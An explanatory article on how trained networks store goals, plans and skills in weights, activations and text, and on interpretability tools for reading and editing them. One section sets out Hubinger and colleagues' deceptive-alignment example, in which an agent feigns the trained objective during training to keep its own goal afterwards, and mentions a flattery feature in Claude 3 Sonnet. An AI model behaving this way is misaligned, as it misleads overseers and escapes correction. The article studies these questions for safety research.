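# Where trained neural networks store goals, plans and skills, and how to read and change them

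## Weights, activations and text: the places where a network can hold information

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the layout of those operations, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers in them, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs score well on some measure. These numbers are the network's *weights*. When the network processes an input, such as a sentence or a picture of a game board, each step of the arithmetic produces further numbers, called *activations*, which are specific to that input. Language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, can hold information in a third place, the text they produce, because they take that text back in as input.

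Some trained networks act as though they have goals. A maze-playing network heads for the exit, and a coding agent works on a bug until the tests pass. In an ordinary program, an engineer could find the line of code that sets the goal, but a trained network usually has no such line. If a network does have a goal, the people overseeing it have reason to ask where the goal is stored and whether they can read or change it there, because two systems with different goals can behave alike for a long time.

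### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out their arithmetic step by step, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of a real one, gpt-oss-120b. Suppose this model receives the words "The capital of France is".

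Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. For each token it looks up a learnt vector, here a list of 2,880 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a running total at the token's position that each of the model's 36 layers reads and adds to. This description of a transformer comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

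Each layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from the *attention heads*, the only components that move information from one position to another. A head working at "is" multiplies the vector there by one learnt matrix, multiplies the vectors at "is" and all earlier positions by another, and takes the dot product of the first result with each of the others. It turns these dot products into shares, one for each position. In a standard transformer the shares sum to one, but each head of gpt-oss-120b has an extra learnt term that lets them sum to less, so that a head can ignore every token. The head then adds up the vectors at those positions in proportion to their shares, passes the sum through two more learnt matrices and adds the result to the stream at "is". A head that gave "France" the largest share by far would bring information about France to the position where the answer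 has to appear. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 64 heads, and each head passes what it carries through just 64 numbers, so a single head can write to only a small subspace of the 2,880-dimensional stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, reports that the models write features into such small subspaces, from which later layers read them.

The second addition comes from the *MLP layer* (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe it, following earlier work, as a memory of keys and values. Each *neuron* in the layer has a key, a pattern that it compares with the current stream, and a value, a vector that it adds in proportion to the match. The layer's output is therefore

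n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

where each v is a neuron's value vector and each n is how strongly that neuron fires. The formula also shows the difference between weights and activations in miniature: the v's are weights, the same for every input, while the n's are activations. In gpt-oss-120b the MLP layers contain 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion weights, and the attention heads less than one billion. Few of those weights act at once, however. The designers split each MLP layer into 128 "experts", and a learnt router picks four of them for each token, so that about 5.1 billion weights take part in processing any one token.

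After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector at "is" by an *unembedding* matrix, which gives one score (a *logit*) for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, ideally "Paris", adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again.

Because the components only add to the stream, the score for "Paris" is, apart from a rescaling step, a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the starting vector. A researcher can read off how much each one contributed directly. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also concludes that in a standard transformer the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Anything an early layer computes and a later layer uses must pass through the stream,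 which is why so many experiments on goals and plans measure or intervene there.

### How long each place keeps its contents

Weights stay the same across all runs and users until someone trains the model again. Activations last for one run. Text lasts as long as it stays in the *context window*, the stretch of text the model can take in at one time. The context window of gpt-oss-120b holds up to 131,072 tokens, although the attention heads in alternate layers attend to only the last 128.

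Activations and text are not entirely separate places to hold information. The software that runs a transformer usually stores some of the activations from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. Even in a long conversation, these stored activations contain nothing that the network could not recompute from the same weights and text, aside from rounding errors.

Text can also carry a late layer's result back to the early layers, because the model reads each token it writes as input to the next pass. Activations in a transformer cannot do this, since within one pass they carry information only from earlier layers to later ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contrasts this single pass with the recurrent loops that one theory of the brain requires. Reasoning models, which write out pages of working before they answer, rely heavily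 on text to reuse earlier results in this way.

Text is also easy to delete. OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning of past turns from a conversation with its gpt-oss models, so anything a model worked out there but left out of its answer is gone by the next turn. Information kept outside the conversation can last longer. OpenAI trained the same models to run code in a notebook that keeps its state between calls. An agent that can save notes to disk may be able to read them after the context window has filled and emptied several times, and a different model could read them too.

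### How training changes the weights

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training. The network receives text and predicts each next token, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens and says the training run took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips.

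*Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as polite answers to questions. In its full form it can change every weight, so the difference between the old network and the new one is a list of numbers as long as the network itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller change, *low-rank adaptation*. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it, which they force to be the product of two thin matrices:

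h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the input to the matrix and h its output. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original network. The width of the thin matrices, the *rank*, sets how many numbers the correction has. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide has about 151 million entries, while a correction of rank 4 has fewer than 100,000. Hu and colleagues applied corrections to two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, and the file they had to save shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. This helps researchers study where a network holds information, because everything the fine-tuning changed is in one small file that they can attach, remove or take apart.

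The AI company Thinking Machines found, in *LoRA Without Regret*, that a low-rank correction can usually match full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but performs worse once the data exceed its capacity. The company also found that correcting the MLP layers works better than correcting attention alone, even with the same number of trained weights. The two methods can perform equally well and still change the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices they produce and found very different structure. It is therefore risky to assume that ordinary fine-tuning puts a behaviour in the same place as a low-rank correction does.

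*Reinforcement learning* does without examples of the right output. The network produces outputs, a procedure outside it gives each a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), applied this to a pretrained language model with mathematical, coding and logic problems. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Simple rules rewarded a correct result and the required format, and the training procedure then scored each answer against its own group:

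advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each good answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each bad one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the good answers and lowers the probability of those in the bad ones. Over 10,400 steps, without human-written solutions to imitate, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

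Reinforcement learning adds surprisingly little information to the weights. Thinking Machines estimates that each answer, marked right or wrong, provides about one bit. Its mathematics run had about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 correction to the eight-billion-weight model it used has three million numbers. One bit per answer is a rough estimate, but Thinking Machines did find in its experiments that rank-1 corrections matched full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning.

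### Networks that play games

Much of the clearest evidence about goals and plans comes from small game-playing networks, many of which are not transformers. Researchers often train them from random weights using only reinforcement learning, with rewards from the game.

A *convolutional* network takes a grid as input, such as the squares of a maze. Each layer applies the same small set of weights at every square, computing that square's new activations from the square and its neighbours. The activations therefore keep the layout of the grid, so a researcher who wants to know what the network represents about the top left corner can look at the activations there. Researchers cannot do this with a language model. The convolutional network's output is typically a score for each possible move.

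A *recurrent* network carries a set of activations, its *hidden state*, from one time step to the next and combines it with each new observation. Some designs also update the hidden state several times before each move. A recurrent network that plays a game can therefore keep information in its activations for the whole game without writing it down, whereas a transformer has to keep that information in its context.

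### Why a single neuron seldom stands for a single thing

A neuron in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated things, so searching the network by noting what makes each neuron fire mostly fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

A network can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four,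 in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

Features stored this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is on, a reading along its neighbour's direction shows about 0.31 of full strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) even if the neighbour is off. The two far corners give negative readings, which the network's output function cuts to zero. If features seldom occur together, such errors are rare and the extra storage is worth having. The tradeoff improves greatly with more dimensions, because although a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

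Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but Ferrando and colleagues cite later evidence of superposition in the early layers of an actual language model. They also point out that features need not line up with neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The residual stream is an example, since nothing in the design makes any of its 2,880 coordinates special.

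Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are combinations of many activations. For example, an old result with word vectors found that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" acts as a direction for "capital of".

### The basic tools

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, for example, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a couplet's first line to predict the word that would end the second. A probe can predict a property accurately even if the network never uses that information.

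A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to separate features that are in superposition. It learns to approximately rebuild an activation vector from a much longer list of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero, so that each feature is more likely to represent one thing. The *Jacobian lens*, a newer method, turns an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say.

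Other tools interfere with the computation. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copies an activation from the second run into the first and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction, often by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see what stops working. Other components sometimes compensate for the loss. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which subtracting multiples of a "positive sentiment" direction from the residual stream made a model write negative text.

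## What counts as a goal, a plan or a skill in a network

The words "goal", "plan" and "skill" come from how we talk about people. To look for goals, plans and skills in a network, researchers need definitions they can test by experiment.

A *goal* is information that determines which outcome a system's behaviour aims for. To test whether part of a network holds a goal, a researcher changes only that part and checks whether the system now pursues a different outcome, and whether it reaches that outcome about as well as it reached the old one. Suppose she edits a few activations in a maze-solving network. If the agent then takes a short route to a different corner, she has probably changed a goal. If it bumps into walls, she has damaged something it needs to navigate and has learnt little about where it was heading.

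A *plan* is a representation of future steps that forms before the system takes them and helps to cause them. To show that a network has a plan, a researcher has to read the later steps from its activations or written notes ahead of time, and changing what she read has to change the steps. Reading alone is not enough, because a probe on an agent entering a long corridor could predict its next ten steps even if the network had represented none of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at FAR.AI, said on the podcast *AXRP* that he and others had both read and changed plans in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

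A *skill* is an ability to carry out a kind of task, whatever the purpose. Long division is useful for both splitting a bill and checking an engineering estimate, so removing the components that perform it should make the network worse at both. If removing a component hurts performance on only one goal, the component might be part of that goal, or part of a skill that the network uses only for that goal.

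Goals also differ from what a system represents about the world. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. The concept of war could be active in both, in which case a probe for that concept would not tell them apart.

### Hard cases

When someone turns a thermostat's dial from 60 to 70 degrees, the thermostat holds the room at 70 as reliably as it held it at 60, so the dial setting is a goal by the test above. Chalmers agrees that even a thermostat plausibly has goals, in a sense that does not require a mind. The switching mechanism works for any temperature, so it counts as a very small skill. Nothing in the thermostat represents what it will do next, so it has no plan. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it has no goal,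 because it has no setting that someone could change to make it do something else equally well.

Suppose an agent in the survival game Craftax walks up to coal and mines it whenever coal comes into view. An observer might say the agent wants coal, even though it may never go looking for any. *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, discusses such "sphex-ish" systems, whose apparent goals come from brittle rules that fail when the inputs change a little. Whether the agent has a goal here depends on how the network computes the behaviour. If one edit makes the agent mine iron as competently as it mined coal, the network stores the target separately from the mining, and the target is a goal, though one that acts only when ore is in view. If the network computes the target and the movements as one response, no such edit exists. The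 mining is a skill only if the agent also uses it for different ends, such as lighting a cave and smelting iron.

In chess, a rook sacrifice may be good only because it allows a checkmate two moves later. A network that plays the sacrifice need not have represented the checkmate, since training on many games could have tuned it to recognise positions where such sacrifices work. To show that the network had a plan, a researcher would have to find the later move in its activations while it is choosing the first one, and show that disrupting that representation changes the choice. If the network keeps no activations from one move to the next, the early representation can help cause the checkmate only indirectly, by leading the network to play the sacrifice. Such a plan lasts for a single pass, and the network has to form it again on the next turn.

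A language model can also play a character, such as a pirate who wants treasure. If the user changes "treasure" to "revenge" in the instructions, the model plays a pirate who wants revenge just as fluently. The character's goal is therefore in the text and lasts only as long as the text does. It can still have real effects if the model has tools. A comment under Richard Ngo's essay *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes a simpler version of this arrangement, the *decision transformer*. This network learns to predict records of agents acting, such as recorded Atari games. When told that the player eventually wins, it predicts the player's moves and makes them. According to the comment, it plays decently without any reward function, although it does not reliably choose the move most likely to win. Changing the pirate's instructions cannot show whether a language model also has goals that persist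 from one character to the next.

### A score that a search consults

Researchers disagree about what form a goal takes inside a network, so they look for goals in different places. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the most explicit form. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training is itself an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that also runs a search, the paper calls the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

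Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, and the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent might competently navigate to a red object instead of the door.

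They also give a simple argument about when training would produce a search at all. Measure the work of choosing good behaviour in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training supplies P bits, which it has to spread over N kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) of those bits on building a search that supplies x bits afresh in every situation. Each situation then receives

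(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that training supplies 1,000 bits, and that learning a search uses 500 of them and adds 10 bits in every kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, tuned rules alone give 100 bits for each kind, while the search and the remaining tuning together give 60. With 100 kinds, tuned rules alone give 10 bits for each, while the search and the remaining tuning give 15. On this model, a network trained on varied tasks is a better place to look for a mesa-objective than one trained on a narrow task. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but they suggest that chess may be a real case, since a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play it well.

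If this view is right, the activations should contain a distinctive pattern. Garriga-Alonso had expected to find numbers rating possible futures, which the network would use to pick the best one and act on it. A researcher could look for that pattern without understanding how the network represents the futures, and might then block long-term goals by setting the numbers to zero. But he had become less confident that this would work. A system could hide its intentions through a short, reactive chain of reasoning that never compares futures. He also expected networks to store short-term goals more efficiently as something like cached skills, which a researcher looking for search would miss. Finding scores would also not show that a goal is long-term because, as Filan pointed out, an agent could score its possible actions only by whether they involve waving its left arm.

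### Tendencies that situations set off

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, holds that when training rewards a behaviour, it strengthens the computations that led to that behaviour in that situation. The result, on this theory, is a collection of "shards", each of which becomes active in situations like those that formed it and steers behaviour towards a particular kind of outcome. A juice shard, for example, makes the network more likely to choose plans that end with juice. Shards may consist of smaller circuits that a researcher can influence separately.

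Someone who accepts this view would look for goals in several places and test the network in several kinds of situation, because a shard may be inactive during any one test. Editing one shard should change part of the behaviour and leave the rest unchanged. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) reports "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations" in a small network, which fits this view better than it fits the idea of a single stored objective. Garriga-Alonso thought the theory "more right than wrong", though he expected a puzzle as demanding as Sokoban to push a network towards one goal and real planning.

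*What goals will AIs have?*, an essay on how future AI agents might turn out, distinguishes between *weighted* mixtures of goals, in which a system trades its goals off against each other, and *if-else* mixtures, in which the situation determines which goal it pursues. The essay describes the maze network as an if-else case, in which the network goes to the top-right corner and, once there, goes to the cheese. Ablating one goal in a weighted mixture should change behaviour wherever that goal has any weight, but in an if-else mixture it might have no effect until the condition changes.

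Carlsmith treats this disagreement as a matter of degree, with goal-directedness ranging from "clean" to "messy". In a clean system, a "goal slot" is separate from a general "goal-pursuing engine" of knowledge and reasoning, so changing the slot's contents would make the same engine pursue a different goal. A messy system runs on a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and habits of attention. People are somewhere in between. They can reason through an unfamiliar task, but a bond trader with good instincts often beats one who reasons out every trade, even though those instincts would fail in cryptocurrency trading. Carlsmith expects pressure for flexibility to favour explicit reasoning, and pressure for speed in a narrow range of situations to favour heuristics. AI systems of roughly human ability will plausibly keep some of both.

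This is a problem for the definition of a goal given above, which requires competence to survive the change. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so that he can donate them to animal welfare, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects what he notices and how roughly he handles the animals. If a network's goals and abilities mix like this, changing what it pursues will also change how well it performs, and someone applying the test strictly would conclude that it has no goal when it has one that is entangled with its abilities. Reporting how much competence survives is safer than giving a yes or no.

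### A picture of the wanted world

Ngo proposes describing a system's goals with a *goal-model* instead of a *utility function*, which gives every possible state of the world a number. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the system wants the world to be. For example, an architect with a cathedral in mind has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together. The architect can tell which changes bring the building closer to that ideal, but might be unable to score every other building that could stand on the site.

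This lets us speak of a distance between a belief and a goal, and of action as closing that distance. Ngo compares this to a rocket that keeps correcting its course towards a target without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. Steering this way works best when the goal is near. A student who hopes to run a major company first has to choose among plans, and Ngo suggests that people do this by checking which plans fit their idea of who they are.

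On this view, a researcher would look for the goal near the network's representation of its surroundings, probably in the same format. The thermostat, for example, holds both the actual and the wanted temperature in degrees. The researcher might edit the network's representation of the wanted state and check whether the agent acts to remove the new difference between the wanted and actual states. She would not need to find a list of scored options. Ngo does not offer such an experiment, and he calls the idea "fairly inchoate", partly because he does not know exactly what a world-model is.

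### Attitudes to propositions

Chalmers draws on the philosophy of mind, where beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*. Each combines an attitude, such as believing or wanting, with a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". He wants interpretability research to recover both parts. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". Chalmers proposes a *thought log*, a running record of a system's propositional attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

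Chalmers places *dispositional* goals and other attitudes, which a system has even while they are inactive, in the weights. He places *occurrent* ones, which are active now, in the activations. He does not assume that the network has separate machinery for beliefs and desires, so his view also allows for networks that mix the two.

Researchers can work out what an activation represents by studying its causes and its effects. Goals are harder than beliefs to identify from their causes. In a network that plays Othello, a researcher can train a probe for "there is a black tile on e4" because she can check the board, but she has no independent record of the network's goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and the labels given to their features can mislead. One feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model flattered its users. Chalmers notes that it might reflect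 a goal of flattering them or just a disposition to do so, as in a person who flatters without thinking about flattery. Goals can appear in plain sentences in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is often inaccurate and incomplete.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies Chalmers's programme to an agent in a navigation task, probing its internals for its plans and its representation of its surroundings. Researchers can then judge whether a wrong turn made sense given what the agent represented, which helps them avoid mistaking a false belief for a different goal.

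### Is a goal only an observer's description?

These views all assume that there is something to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people take an "intentional stance" towards some systems, explaining them by beliefs and goals because this predicts their behaviour well. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) summarise the stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

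Several measures of goal-directedness are based on how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a system, as a device that maps inputs to outputs and as an agent that pursues an objective, and uses only the system's behaviour to calculate how probable each is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts with a utility function and considers policies that achieve a given average utility but are otherwise as random as possible. The system's score depends on how well the best of these policies predicts its behaviour.

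Researchers can explain the same behaviour with many different goals. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick has a behavioural objective, if doing exactly what it does counts as an objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking inside the network does not remove the problem, because a probe's result depends on what the researcher takes the internal states to mean. Its example is Xu and Rivera's method, which trains classifiers on activations to separate networks trained with sparse loss functions from those trained with dense ones, and treats sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. The classifier may detect a real difference, but researchers still have to decide whether that difference amounts to having goals. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

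The best reply is to rely less on the word "goal" and more on the results of interventions. If changing one activation makes an agent navigate competently to a different corner, that result holds whether or not anyone calls the activation a goal. Experiments inside the network can also distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary behaviour equally well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* notes that behavioural tests can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues it optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Chalmers argues that a complete account of the network's arithmetic could predict every action and still leave out patterns that a description in terms of goals captures.

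A claim that a network has a goal should also predict how the network will behave in unfamiliar situations. Saying that the agent in the red-door maze seeks red things, for example, predicts what it will do when the door is blue. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who makes no such prediction, saying of a trained model, "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution."

The objection still has some force when researchers name the goal. If editing an activation redirects an agent to a red object, the activation affects where the agent goes, but the result is consistent with "seek red things", "seek bright things" and "seek things that look like the old doors". Researchers can rule out some of these by testing more objects, but they choose which alternatives to test.

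## Built-in, learnt and generated control information

Changing a system's goal requires finding it, and where it is stored depends partly on where it came from. Information that controls behaviour is *built-in* if engineers wrote it before the system ran, *learnt* if training put it into the weights, and *generated* if the system produced it while running. A user's request is input, but whatever the system computes from it is generated.

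The origin of control information is separate from its location, which can be code, weights, activations or text. Origin often predicts location, because engineers mostly write code and training changes weights. But engineers also write text, such as the standing instructions given to a chatbot before every conversation, and some agents write code.

### The same goal in three places

Consider an agent on a number line. Its position is x, and at each step it moves by

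sign(g − x)

The agent's step is +1 when its goal g is greater than its position x, −1 when g is smaller and 0 when they are equal. With g = 3 and x = 1, the agent moves to 2, then to 3, and stops. There are at least three ways to build this agent.

An engineer could write g = 3 in the agent's program. Or the agent could be a single neuron that outputs sign(wx + b), where training has produced w = −1 and b = 3. Or it could be a network that reads the instruction "go to 3", computes an activation a = 3 from it, and outputs sign(a − x). From x = 1, all three move right. To send them to −2 instead, someone has to do something different in each case:

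| Where the 3 is | Edit that sends the agent to −2 | How long the edit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A constant in the code | Change g to −2 | Until someone edits the program again |
| A bias in the weights | Change b to −2 | Until someone edits or retrains the network |
| An activation computed from an instruction | Change the instruction to "go to −2", or overwrite a with −2 | While the new instruction is in the input, or while the researcher keeps overwriting a |

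The single neuron has no input for instructions, so a new instruction would not affect it. The instruction-following network's weights hold a more general ability to turn instructions into destinations, so they contain no 3 to edit. Adding a bias of −5 to the network's output would send it to −2 when the instruction is "go to 3", but also to 0 when the instruction is "go to 5".

Finding the right number is not always enough to change a goal correctly. A neuron with w = −2 and b = 6 behaves exactly like the one above, because it stops where wx + b is zero, at x = 3. A researcher who assumed b was the goal and set it to −2 would send this agent to −1 instead of −2.

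An edit can also redirect an agent without changing its stored goal. Subtracting 5 from the original neuron's sum at every step turns 3 − x into −2 − x, so the agent goes to −2 although its weights still contain the 3. Steering an agent by editing its activations therefore does not show that its goal came from them.

### Examples from real systems

| | Built-in | Learnt | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
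| **Goal** | Thermostat rules that keep a room between 70 and 72 degrees | A maze-playing network's tendency to head for the cheese | A subgoal that the agent program Soar creates when its rules leave the next action undecided |
| **Plan** | A fixed series of calls to a language model: answer, criticise, revise | The bug-fixing routine that coding agents fall back on without instructions | A to-do list that a coding agent writes for its current task |
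| **Skill** | A script that extracts the form fields from a PDF | DeepSeek-R1's ability to solve competition mathematics problems | Small programs that Voyager, an agent in the game Minecraft, writes and saves for later use |

Several of these examples come from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The thermostat is a set of if-then rules from a 1972 book by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. One rule turns the furnace on if it is off and the temperature is below 70. Soar also uses if-then rules to choose actions, and it creates a subgoal when no action is valid or several tie. Voyager's programs are generated information in the form of code.

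The learnt plan is the least certain entry. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents still followed workflows from their training after the plan was removed from their instructions. But the evidence is the agents' actions, which a chain of habits could also produce without a plan. For example, finishing a patch might trigger running a test.

### Memory in language agents

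A *language agent* is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores the information that must last between calls. Sumers and colleagues divide this information into four kinds of memory. *Working memory* contains the material for the current decision, including recent observations and the agent's active goals. *Episodic memory* contains past experiences, and *semantic memory* contains facts. *Procedural memory* contains ways of doing things, some of which are explicit in the agent's code and some implicit in the model's weights.

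Suppose a household agent has the goal of cleaning the dishes. Its code takes that goal from working memory and fetches a note from semantic memory, "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", which the agent wrote after an earlier failure. The code puts both into a prompt. The model's weights turn the prompt into a proposed action, and the code saves the action in working memory and carries it out. Each prompt contains only part of working memory, so an agent can have an active goal that is missing from a particular prompt.

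Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier to let an agent write to its procedural memory than to let it write to its store of facts or experiences, because new procedures can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. Their scheme fits agents that receive their goals as text. They treat the weights as implicit procedures, so the scheme has no obvious place for a goal stored in the weights, such as the maze network's.

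Other surveys use different categories. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates text, weights and hidden states, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups stored activations with edits to the weights as "parametric" memory, even though the edits usually last much longer.

### Objectives in the weights and objectives read from the input

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a trained system with its own objective could come to act on the objective it was trained for. Training could *internalise* the training objective, adjusting the system's own objective until the two match. Alternatively, the system could *model* the training objective, working out from its input what training rewards and holding this as a belief. Similarly, humans can work out that natural selection favours passing on genes and still care about food and company for their own sake.

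A system that models the training objective without adopting it might still act on it for strategic reasons, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. In their example, an agent's objective is to reach corner B of a small grid, but training rewards reaching corner A. Only the first two of five episodes are training. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the other three. An agent that knew this and cared about later episodes would go to A until training ended.

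Training could also make the agent's objective "point to" its model of the training objective, so that it pursues whatever it believes that objective to be. The instruction-following agent on the number line works similarly, since its weights make it go wherever the instruction directs it.

This complicates the test for a goal. Suppose a researcher convinces the deceptive agent that training now rewards corner C. This changes only a subgoal, and the agent's objective is still B. But during training the agent would go to C just as competently, so the edit would seem to have changed its goal. To detect the difference, the researcher would also have to convince the agent that training is over. A deceptive agent would then head for B, while an agent whose objective points to the training objective would still go to C.

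In an analysis they call speculative, Hubinger and colleagues give reasons why training might favour each arrangement. Reading an objective from the input requires storing less in the weights, because the environment supplies the details. Internalising the objective means the agent doesn't have to infer it each time. They also point out that training can put information about the training objective into the weights without making it a goal, for example as an expectation about which tasks are likely.

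### MuZero: a hand-written search over a learnt model

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari games, combines built-in, learnt and generated control information in a single decision. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learnt three functions without being given the rules of the games. The first turns the current position into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third predicts which moves look promising and how well the game will go.

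Engineers wrote the search that uses these functions. It explores imagined continuations, and at each position it follows the move with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and P is the network's initial estimate of how promising the move is. n is how often the search has tried the move, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is about 1.25. Suppose N is 100. An often-tried move with Q = 0.6, P = 0.5 and n = 60 scores about 0.70. A rarely tried move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.1 and n = 4 scores 0.75, so the search tries that move next. The formula is built-in, the function that produces P is learnt, and the search generates Q, N and n as it runs. In board games MuZero runs 800 of these simulations for each move, and the resulting tree contains a generated plan.

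MuZero's goal is harder to locate. When the search in its predecessor, AlphaZero, reached the end of an imagined game, it got the value of the result from a simulator that engineers had written. A programmer could edit that simulator to count checkmate as a loss for the winner, although the network's estimates for unfinished games would still reflect the old scoring. MuZero's search has no such code to edit, because it uses the network's predictions even at the end of a game. The search code selects moves that lead to high predicted values, but only the weights determine which positions have them.

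Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar design, which combines a hand-written search with a model trained to predict the reward, to avoid some mismatches between the training objective and the system's own objective. Training would then favour accurate reward predictions even where inaccurate ones happened to produce good behaviour. But they add that the learnt model could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

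Training MuZero also stores the results of search in its weights, because P learns to match the moves that the search preferred. On Atari games, the network played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing moves without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues conclude that the network had internalised the benefits of search, though longer searches helped much more in Go than in Atari. Some game-playing networks learn to plan without a built-in search module.

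### Instructions in a system prompt

A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before the user's messages. It is built-in information, but it controls behaviour less reliably than the same instruction in code. A program containing g = 3 always uses 3, while a model given "go to 3" goes there only if its weights make it follow the instruction.

Liu and colleagues measured how much such text controls what a model does. The system prompt of SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, tells the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. They analysed 21,120 runs across four models and eight versions of this plan, and scored each run on whether it covered the steps, took them in order and added no others. The models varied a good deal. Devstral-small usually took the steps in order but added some of its own, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing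 the bug.

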